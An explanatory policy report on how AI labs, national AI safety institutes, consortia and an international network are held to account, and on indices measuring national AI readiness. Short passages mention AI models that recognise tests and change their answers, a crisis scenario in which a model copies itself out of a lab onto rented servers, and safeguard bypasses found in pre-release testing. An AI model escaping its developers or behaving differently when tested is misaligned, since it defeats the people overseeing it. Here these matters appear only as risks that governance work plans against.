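# AI safety labs, consortia and networks: what they do for a country's AI safety and how they are held to account

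## What these bodies are and what accountability means

Governing the risks of advanced AI involves finding out what the systems can do, deciding which dangers are tolerable, and acting when something goes wrong. In medicine or aviation, a regulator does much of this work under a statute, but in AI a large share of it falls to the companies that build the most capable systems, government testing institutes, consortia, and an international network that links the institutes. A country's readiness for AI risks (how far it has working rules, testing, reporting and response) therefore depends partly on organisations that mostly cannot give orders and may not have to answer to anyone.

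### Four kinds of body

A lab is a company that develops frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are examples. Each lab has its own models, including unreleased ones, and starts with knowledge that outsiders lack about how it trained them and what went wrong in testing. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most evaluations of the most advanced models at that time took place inside the leading companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

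A national institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, usually without power to regulate. The first was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Under the narrow remit the UK government gave it, the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and does not aim to designate any system as safe. Its advantage is that it is part of the state. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments guard that knowledge closely. The founding paper therefore reserves national security evaluations for governments. It also suggests that the institute could act as a go-between for firms, because competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what rivals can tell each other.

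A consortium is a standing group of organisations that pool work, money or information under agreed membership terms. The main example among labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A single lab sees only the attacks on its own models, but in March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. This can include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Governments run consortia too. The US standards agency NIST brought together more than 280 organisations in a consortium tied to the American AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include innovation and adoption.

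The last of the four is a single organisation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network works on shared methods because two institutes that test the same model under different settings can get different scores without either making a mistake, and neither can fix this alone. In 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and the settings under which a model produces its answers,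 how to score those answers, and how to draw out a model's full ability.

### Why governments came to rely on them

Governments were short of time and of people who could test frontier models, and most of those people worked for the companies that made the models. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that a publicly funded institute has to compete with generously funded companies for engineers. UK AISI hired several researchers from large AI companies, then opened an office in San Francisco to be near more of them.

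Timing was the other difficulty. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* links the first institutes to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new, and the technology is hard to change once they are clear. Parliaments legislate slowly, and in 2023 they would have been legislating about systems that few officials understood. A testing institute let a government start learning at once, without a new law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that UK AISI was created by ministerial decision.

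### Origins, July 2023 to May 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges. They include red-teaming by insiders and outsiders (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), protection for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and public reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The companies also promised to establish or join a forum for shared standards and information.

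Where these pledges mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time. The companies also meant the pledges to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met there with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models, both before and after release. Until then the companies alone had judged whether their models were safe. Britain launched its institute at the summit, building on a taskforce that was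 a few months old. The United States, Japan and Singapore set up institutes over the following months, and the European Union created an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council recounts. (The American institute has since changed its name twice and is now CAISSI.)

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced one document for companies and another for governments. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains how the company will stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

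The governments' document was the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which the same ten countries and the European Union declared a shared ambition to build an international network. The Network followed in November 2024. Its membership has never matched the list of signatories. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not current members, while Kenya is a member but did not sign.

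### Voluntary and statutory arrangements

An arrangement is voluntary if a body chooses to take it on and can drop it, and statutory if legislation creates the duty and empowers an authority to enforce it. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 were all voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the September 2026 White House accord is also voluntary, although its six signatories have now set dates for hiring outside auditors.

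The difference shows mainly when a developer stops cooperating. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give UK AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The institute had no legal power to compel them. Rost adds that when a lab declines, no one is obliged to tell Parliament or the public. By contrast, the EU's AI Office is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise, and it can request information from the companies that provide models and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

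Some arrangements fall between voluntary and legally binding. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it may face legal risk even though no law required the promise. Membership in the NIST AI Consortium is also voluntary, but each member signs a contract with the agency in the form of a research agreement.

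### Accountability in three parts

People often call an organisation "accountable" simply to praise it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, in which one party can call another to account. The Seoul commitments show why this distinction matters. One of their three headings states that companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely. Under it, each company commits to maintaining internal governance frameworks and assigning roles and resources, but the text names no outside body to which the company must justify itself.

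Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The relationship has three stages, which scholars commonly call information, debate and judgement.

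Suppose a drug maker wants to sell a new heart medicine. In the information stage, it must give the medicines regulator the results of its trials, including the disappointing ones. In the debate stage, the regulator's reviewers ask why so many patients left one trial early and whether the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. The company has to answer, and the reviewers can reject an answer as inadequate. In the judgment stage, the regulator approves the drug, restricts its use or refuses it, and it can withdraw approval later if patients come to harm. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences.

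Each stage depends on the others. If the company published its trial data but nobody could question it, patients would have to interpret the data themselves. If reviewers could question the company but nobody could act on the answers, the company would face no consequences for a poor answer. A regulator that could ban drugs but never saw the data would have to guess which ones to ban.

The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI is a close real example, and Rost rates it "strong" on accountability. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. Advisory committees and Congress provide the debate. The agency can order recalls, demand new labels and withdraw authorisation. Accountability is weaker once a device is on the market, because the agency then relies much more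 on what manufacturers choose to report about themselves.

Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, without the third stage. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". The sanction can be something other than a fine, and someone other than the forum can impose it. For example, an ombudsman or audit office usually cannot enforce its findings, but it exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A national institute without power over labs could work similarly if someone with power acts on its findings.

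Rost also applied the three conditions to AI bodies, rating UK AISI "adequate" and the labs' voluntary commitments "failing". These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost's test is stricter than Bovens's. It requires an independent forum and demonstrated enforcement, while Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Bad publicity can count as a consequence for Bovens, and labs certainly face that. The low rating for voluntary commitments still looks right, because Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and a lab under a purely voluntary pledge largely decides what to disclose and whose questions to answer. The rating covers only the pledges, and a lab may also have statutory duties, such as the incident reporting that California now requires.

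### Transparency, independence and legitimacy

People often mistake three other qualities for accountability, and transparency is the closest to it. A forum needs information before it can ask sensible questions, but Bovens points out that openness does not guarantee scrutiny by any particular forum. A lab that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, but whether it is accountable depends on who can demand a better report.

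Independence means not being controlled by those whose work you judge. It makes a forum's verdict more believable, but an independent forum may or may not be accountable to anyone itself. Independence and accountability can conflict. For example, UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of the British government, which gives ministers direct control over it but makes it less independent of them.

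Legitimacy concerns the right to hold authority. For Rost, it requires reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept. UK AISI does worse on legitimacy than on accountability, partly because no legislation created it and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. A strong mandate does not guarantee accountability either. The EU's AI Act has the strongest democratic authorisation of the six cases, but its accountability is "strained" because it relies heavily on companies assessing themselves and many member states were slow to appoint enforcers.

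Consultation also differs from accountability as Bovens uses the word. A body that invites comments on a draft policy is taking advice before it acts, and accountability comes afterwards.

### The question to put to each body

Anyone who funds, joins or scrutinises one of these bodies needs to know who can require it to explain its actions and what happens if the explanation is poor. Both vary from body to body.

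A national institute usually answers to a minister, who answers to a parliament. On the day UK AISI was launched, the science secretary wrote to the chair of a House of Lords committee to describe the new body (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). A letter only provides information, but a committee can follow it with questions, and a minister who answers badly can be damaged politically.

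The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium whose member firms fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it, according to its *Our mission* page. Nothing in this structure lets outsiders hold the firms to account, though the firms can hold their own staff to account. A lab answers to its board and investors, and to public authorities only as far as the law requires. Each member of the Network answers to its own government.

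Joint work makes it harder for outsiders to tell who should answer for a result, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. For example, a lab might train a model following a consortium's safety practice, and an institute might test it with a method agreed in the Network. If the model then causes serious harm, the lab, the consortium, the institute and the Network can each truthfully say that they did only part of the work.

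## Measuring national readiness and the accountability of a body

A country can have a national institute, a seat in the Network and several labs on its territory, and still have nobody who could stop a dangerous model. Anyone measuring readiness therefore has to distinguish between bodies and capabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) defines a capability as a function that a government can apply to a target. One example is shutting down a model that runs on rented computers, which an institute may or may not be able to do.

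Officials can test a country's readiness with a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself out of a lab and onto rented cloud computers. They would ask who would detect the escape, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and which legal powers would let it shut the model down. An institute with good researchers might help detect the escape, but the power to shut the model down has to come from the law.

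Of two measuring tools from 2026, one assesses whole countries using public documents. The other rates particular arrangements, including UK AISI and the labs' voluntary commitments, partly on whether anyone can question and correct them.

### How the 24-country assessment works

The country assessment is part of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. It covers 13 high-income countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil. The three lower-income countries it covers are Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

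The assessment has six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- safety research, model testing and deployment controls
- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks
- watching for risks and responding to emergencies
- who is responsible for what, including for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation across borders, training and public participation

These contain 22 indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no facts. For example, one fact under incident reporting is whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.

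For each fact, the assessors looked for a public document and recorded its title, publisher, date and web address. Laws and bodies had to exist on 31 August 2026. Actions such as enforcement or emergency exercises had to fall between January 2024 and that date. A general cybersecurity law counted only if it mentioned AI, and passing a rule did not satisfy an indicator about implementation.

The assessors then gave each country a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. A country can meet most of a tier's conditions and still miss that tier, because the assessors did not add up points. On incident reporting, Tier A requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of authorities handling a real incident. A country with the channel and the duty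 but no such record gets Tier B.

Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". There is no overall score for a country and no ranking.

### What an institute, a consortium or Network membership earns

A national institute matters most for indicator 2.1, which covers safety research and risk assessment. It has six facts.

| Fact | What has to exist | Who would usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
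| 2.1.1 | A national AI safety research institution, laboratory or programme | National institute |
| 2.1.2 | Dedicated government funding for AI safety research | The ministry that pays for the institute |
| 2.1.3 | An official method for assessing or classifying AI risks | National institute or ministry |
| 2.1.4 | An official report on AI safety or risk since 2024 | National institute |
| 2.1.5 | Safety research by domestic institutions since 2024 | Institute, lab, consortium or university |
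| 2.1.6 | Participation in international safety research or joint testing | Institute, often through the Network |

A country reaches Tier B as soon as it opens an institute. Dedicated funding and one published report raise it to A, and adding an official method for classifying risks raises it to S, the top tier. A government can therefore reach S before its institute has tested any models. The last two facts affect the tier only when a country has no institute, official risk method or official report, in which case either fact alone is enough for a C.

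The institute's existence also counts as evidence under regulatory coordination (1.2.4), and its budget under government resources (1.3.3). An official evaluation programme that publishes conclusions about particular models is enough for Tier A on independent verification, even if the programme is voluntary.

Membership of the Network counts as a separate fact (6.1.1). A joint test with other members can count under three indicators: research cooperation (2.1.6), shared evaluation (2.2.4) and international participation (6.1.5). The rules allow this as long as the same fact does not count twice within one indicator.

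None of the 130 facts is about consortium membership, but a consortium's benchmark or safety tools could count as domestic work, and its members' signed pledges could count as safety commitments. The agreement under which Frontier Model Forum members warn each other about threats is harder to classify. One fact is about formal arrangements for sharing incident information, but the appendix lists national legal databases as its source, and those would not include a private agreement.

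### Where countries are strong and weak

The 24 countries are strongest on institutions and organisation. About two-thirds have stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half have them for AI laws and policies and for coordination between agencies. Nearly half have them for safety research, which is the indicator an institute does most to improve.

The figures are lower for practical control over models. Fewer than 40% of countries have stable arrangements for red teaming and safety audits, about a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth (around five of the 24) for deployment controls, meaning the rules and powers to restrict a system or take it out of use. Similarly, about two-thirds of countries have stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring risks, but only around 40% have them for responding to an incident and learning from it.

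Some of this difference comes from how strict the conditions are. A country can reach Tier A on standards with published standards, a seat on the international standards committee and a work plan. On deployment controls, Tier A requires a public record that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country with strong powers that it has not yet needed would get a B at best. The one-fifth figure therefore counts countries that have used their controls, and more countries may have them.

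The World Internet Conference also compares income groups, using percentages of assessments instead of percentages of countries. The institutions dimension has four indicators, so the 13 high-income countries receive 52 assessments. A tier with 27 of the 52 assessments has a share of 52%, and a tier with three has 6%. One country can be in Tier S for its laws and Tier C for its standards, so a share of 52% does not mean that 52% of the countries are in that tier.

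Changing one assessment moves a share for the high-income group by about two percentage points. The lowest income group has only three countries, which gives it 12 assessments in this dimension, so changing one moves a share by more than eight points. The lowest income group's shares are therefore less reliable in comparisons between rich and poor countries.

### Scoring a country whose institute has no access

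Suppose a minister sets up an institute with its own budget. The institute publishes a scheme for classifying AI risks, a yearly report and a benchmark that it keeps up to date. It runs a programme to evaluate models anyone can download, publishes the results, and joins the Network's tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). A ministry leads on AI policy and publishes records of its meetings. The country also takes part in the OECD's work on AI and in the international standards committee.

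However, no lab lets the institute test a model before release. The country has no labs of its own and no AI legislation, and no authority receives incident reports or can restrict a model. Applying the published conditions to eight of the 22 indicators gives the following result.

| Indicator | Tier without access | Main reason | Tier with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Coordination and regulators | B | A lead ministry, but no regulator with legal powers | B |
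| 2.1 Safety research | S | Institute, funding, risk scheme and report | S |
| 2.2 Benchmarks and test data | A | A maintained benchmark and joint testing | A |
| 2.3 Red teaming and audits | A | Published tests of downloadable models and agents | S |
| 2.4 Deployment controls | D | No power or procedure to restrict a model | D |
| 3.2 Incident reporting | D | No channel, duty or record of handling incidents | D |
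| 3.3 Independent verification | A | An official programme with published findings | A |
| 6.1 International participation | A | The Network, the OECD and the standards committee | A |

Five of the eight indicators count as stable. If every lab then agreed to pre-deployment testing, only the red teaming indicator would change, rising from A to S. Both tiers count as stable, so the country's total would stay at five. Even the rise to S is uncertain, because the appendix names legal databases as the source for pre-deployment arrangements, and a voluntary agreement might not appear in them.

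The missing legal powers appear in the tiers as two Ds. An official who uses this assessment should therefore read the tiers for deployment controls and incident reporting before the one for safety research. The official should also ask the institute which models it tested before release, because the published tiers do not include that information.

### How far to trust the country results

When assessors rely on public documents, a government that publishes little will look less ready than it is. A "no" means that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, and the World Internet Conference acknowledges that the arrangement may exist anyway. Institutes also do some of their most important work on national security risks, where they cannot publish everything they find.

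Some of the assessors also came from organisations in China, one of the countries assessed. The World Internet Conference (2026) states in a notice that its headquarters are in Beijing. Three people co-led the report, one each from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. The Beijing institute also had staff in the writing group, and the contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The institute publishes its own safety benchmark, and this kind of evidence can raise a country's tier.

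This is a conflict of interest, but the tier conditions are a partial safeguard because they are public and specific, so readers can check a country's tier against its laws and official websites. The absence of a ranking also reduces the temptation to favour anyone. By contrast, *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the centre's own index, which places the United States first and China second.

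A much larger index gives a less favourable picture of institutions. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gave 135 countries a score out of 100 for how far their AI governance protects people in practice. The average was about 35. Governments in 126 countries had committed to responsible AI, but only 28 countries, about one in five, had built independent oversight bodies. Where a country had an active framework for a policy area, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases.

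Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of countries, since more than half of the 24 are rich. The two assessments also define an institution differently. A lead ministry that publishes its decisions and acts jointly with other departments can reach Tier A for coordination without being independent of the government. Adams and colleagues also asked a broader question, about rights, workers and governments' own use of AI, and did not assess the conduct of AI companies. Their data end in September 2025, and the British and Canadian governments helped fund the work. The 24-country assessment is more relevant to readiness for frontier risks, while the larger index is a better guide to whether an oversight body is independent.

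### Testing a capability directly

Neither index can establish whether a government would respond well in an actual crisis. Mengesha and colleagues propose testing capabilities against many different crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. They point to Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020 and preparations did not account for COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms.

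The method starts with four kinds of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber attacks. It then varies three features of the crisis, such as whether someone intended it, to produce eight scenarios for each threat. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

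In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis, with mobilising institutions qualifying in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing.

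The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the researchers treat its rankings as tentative. Still, it gives a reason to worry about the pattern in the 24 countries, where coordination is common and stable deployment controls are rare.

A cheaper test is an exercise in which officials act out a crisis. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes participants who had no agreed trigger for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and who spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. A country could have an emergency plan, and receive credit for it in an index, without discovering this problem.

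### Rost's six questions

The country assessment records whether an institute exists and what it publishes, but provides little information about whether the institute is accountable to anyone or can make a lab change its practices. In April 2026 Rost examined those questions in six arrangements: sentencing algorithms in American courts, the regulation of AI medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections (as a model for AI), UK AISI, and the labs' voluntary commitments.

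Rost chose cases that differ in level of government, design, field and the capability of the AI. He rated each one on the same six questions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. An appendix gives the conditions for each rating. On accountability, for example, an arrangement is adequate if information, debate and consequences are all present with limited gaps, strained if at least one is badly impaired, and failing if at least one is absent. The table gives his ratings for the two arrangements that matter most here.

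| Dimension | Question | UK AISI | Labs' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected reasonably accept the reasons for decisions? | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Are there information, debate and consequences, with an independent forum? | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct, restrict or halt the AI system? | Failing | Strained |
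| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions effectively? | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it can work? | Adequate | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Failing |

UK AISI does adequately on accountability because it publishes evaluation results and a parliamentary committee can scrutinise it. It fails on corrigibility because it cannot compel a lab to disclose anything or change a model, and it cannot block a release. Its rating for non-domination reflects the labs' ability to withdraw cooperation at any time. International cooperation and shared testing tools support the adequate rating for subsidiarity. Resilience is strained because no law protects the institute and no other body would replace it, although anyone could keep using Inspect, its open-source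 testing software.

The voluntary commitments fail on four of the six dimensions. The labs define the risks, run the tests and interpret the results. Outside observers said that Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety framework weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification, and people affected by such a decision cannot challenge it. When senior safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, no external mechanism took over their role. Corrigibility is strained but does not fail, because labs can correct their own systems and several have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests.

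### How far to trust Rost's ratings

Rost alone devised the framework, chose the cases and gave every rating. He acknowledges that another analyst could disagree, and marks three ratings as borderline. The corrigibility ratings are also open to challenge. UK AISI gets the lower one even though it deals with the same labs, which can correct their models just as well when a British institute is testing them. Rost's question is about outside mechanisms, and both should probably fail that test. He concedes that a reviewer could conclude this about the labs.

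The "adequate" accountability rating for UK AISI makes sense as a judgement about whether the institute answers to Parliament. It would be too generous if it referred to whether the labs answer to the institute, because the institute cannot impose consequences on them.

Other raters also find the labs' arrangements weak, but they find large differences between companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded nine companies on areas including governance and accountability, where the best grade was a B and four companies got an F. No company scored above C+ overall, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Rost was rating the voluntary system the companies share, so a well-run company can get a B even if that system fails. A board member or investor looking at one lab needs the company's grade as well as Rost's rating.

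Some of Rost's evidence is out of date. He described the Network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal after the United States withdrew from joint testing, but in February 2026 an American agency announced guidance that the Network's members had agreed on. His ratings also predate the White House accord of September 2026. If the outside auditors start work and publish their findings, information about the labs will no longer come only from the labs.

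The most serious limitation is that the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions. Rost ordered the cases by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. Leaving out the nuclear example, the number of strained or failing ratings is three for sentencing algorithms, one for medical devices, three for the EU's AI Act, four for UK AISI and six for the voluntary commitments. The problems broadly increase along that order, but the most capable models also have the weakest institutions around them, so ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit about as well. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are three, one, three and four, which show little trend.

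If weak design is the cause, a law that let UK AISI demand access and block releases would fix its worst rating. If the cause is the models' abilities, the law would achieve less, because an institute with full legal powers would still have to work out whether the behaviour it saw in tests would continue after release. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can recognise a test with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers.

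## Checking a national institute's mandate, money and independence

A national institute usually cannot order a lab to do anything, so its influence depends on whether people believe its findings. People have less reason to believe them if a minister can narrow the institute's mandate, cut its budget or dismiss its head after an unwelcome result. Anyone who sets up, funds or scrutinises an institute can use the eight checks below to find out how exposed it is to this kind of pressure. Most of the checks need only public documents.

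| Check | A good answer | What a bad answer leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that sets the institute's purpose and protects its existence | A new government can close or absorb it by announcement |
| Changes to the mandate | The legislature approves changes, or can comment before they take effect | Awkward subjects drop out of the institute's work |
| Budget and its source | Public money, on its own budget line, for several years | Cuts after bad news, or dependence on labs for staff and computing |
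| Head | Open competition, a fixed term, removal only for stated reasons | A head who avoids trouble, or a post that keeps falling vacant |
| Chain of command | One named superior, in writing, who cannot edit findings | Outsiders cannot tell who asked for a change |
| Conflicts of interest | Public declarations, and rules on shares, recusal and later jobs | Staff go easy on a past or future employer |
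| Publication | A duty to publish by a deadline, with narrow security exceptions | Silence that nobody has to explain |
| Scrutiny by a legislature | A named committee with regular hearings, some of them private | Problems come out through leaks |

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, would pass all eight checks. The British institute is much larger and more open, but in 2026 both moved closer to their heads of government.

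### Legal basis

Ministers created UK AISI without a statute, so they could close it without one. The American institute also began without a statute, as a unit of NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither name change needed a vote in Congress.

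A "statutory footing" for an institute can mean a law that protects the institute itself, by fixing its purpose and obliging it to publish, or a law that gives it powers over labs, such as the power to delay a release. British debate has mostly been about powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark made no commitment and replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

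The question came up again in June 2026, when a peer told the House of Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The peer asked for a power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models beforehand. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reports that speakers at an event in Parliament that September called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute.

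A government that does not want to regulate labs could still pass a law that protects its institute. Such a law would make the remaining checks much easier to pass, though it would not have stopped Anthropic.

### Who can change the mandate

Peter Kyle, then the British science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that UK AISI was changing "Safety" in its name to "Security". DSIT (2025), the science department that housed the institute, called this a "reset". Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee.

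The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. He had launched a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

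The new scope was narrower on social harms but still included the risks that most worry frontier AI researchers. Kyle wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A minister can have good reasons for giving a small body fewer subjects, but the procedure is weak. The committee got its explanation after the announcement, and a later minister could drop loss of control with a similar letter.

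A government can fix this without a statute by publishing the mandate as a single document and promising to send any proposed change to a named committee some weeks before it takes effect. Ministers would still decide, but they would have to defend the change while it could still be stopped.

### Budget and its source

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. According to Out-Law News, the chancellor pledged it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which set departmental budgets several years ahead. That would fund the institute for a little over three and a half years at the current rate. Funding set this far ahead makes it harder for a government to quietly punish the institute for one report it dislikes, although the government can reopen its own spending plans.

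ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, which is plausible for people whom labs also want to hire, the whole budget would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing.

A small budget can also make findings wrong. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which UK AISI argued that cheap evaluations may underestimate what a model can do in a cyber-attack. An institute that can afford only short tests might therefore report that a model is less dangerous than it is, even if nobody has pressured it. A legislator reviewing the budget should ask how much is spent on computing for tests and which tests the institute skipped because of cost.

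The source of an institute's money matters as well as the amount. Both institutes run on public money, as they should, but labs can also help in kind, with free use of their models or staff on loan. Each institute should publish a list of such help. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This request is less worrying than a gift, because Congress would control the money and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

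### Appointing and removing the head

Two people of equal rank lead UK AISI. The chief research officer is responsible for the science, and the director for policy, national security and operations. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertised the director's post in June 2026 at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. Civil service rules require open competition and appointment on merit, and an applicant who thinks the department broke these rules can complain to the Civil Service Commission.

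The rules do more to protect how the director is appointed than to keep the director in post. The job advert gives a minimum stay of three years, but only as an expectation that binds neither side. Having two leaders helps a little, because someone would still lead the scientific work if ministers moved the director.

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute. He had also advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). A political past is a reason to look closely at how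 someone got the job, but this appointment is unlikely to have been a reward for party loyalty, since a Labour government was in office.

The American centre has had much less stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an official described the appointment as interim from the start. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still did not have one in early November.

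An acting head with another full-time job has little time for the institute. Acting heads are also poorly placed to refuse a request from the White House, because they have no fixed term.

### The chain of command

UK AISI belonged to the science department until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke the department up. Responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute is part of the Cabinet Office's new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

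A year earlier, the plan had apparently been to move it the other way, out of government. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* described the £240 million as money for an institute that was becoming an arm's length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

The institute is now in the same office as an AI Taskforce. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the taskforce will use AI to transform public services and unlock growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and is also the minister MPs write to about AI safety. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that the taskforce wanted hospitals to use, he would have an interest in both sides of the argument. MPs should ask whether the taskforce sees the institute's findings before publication and whether it can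 ask for changes.

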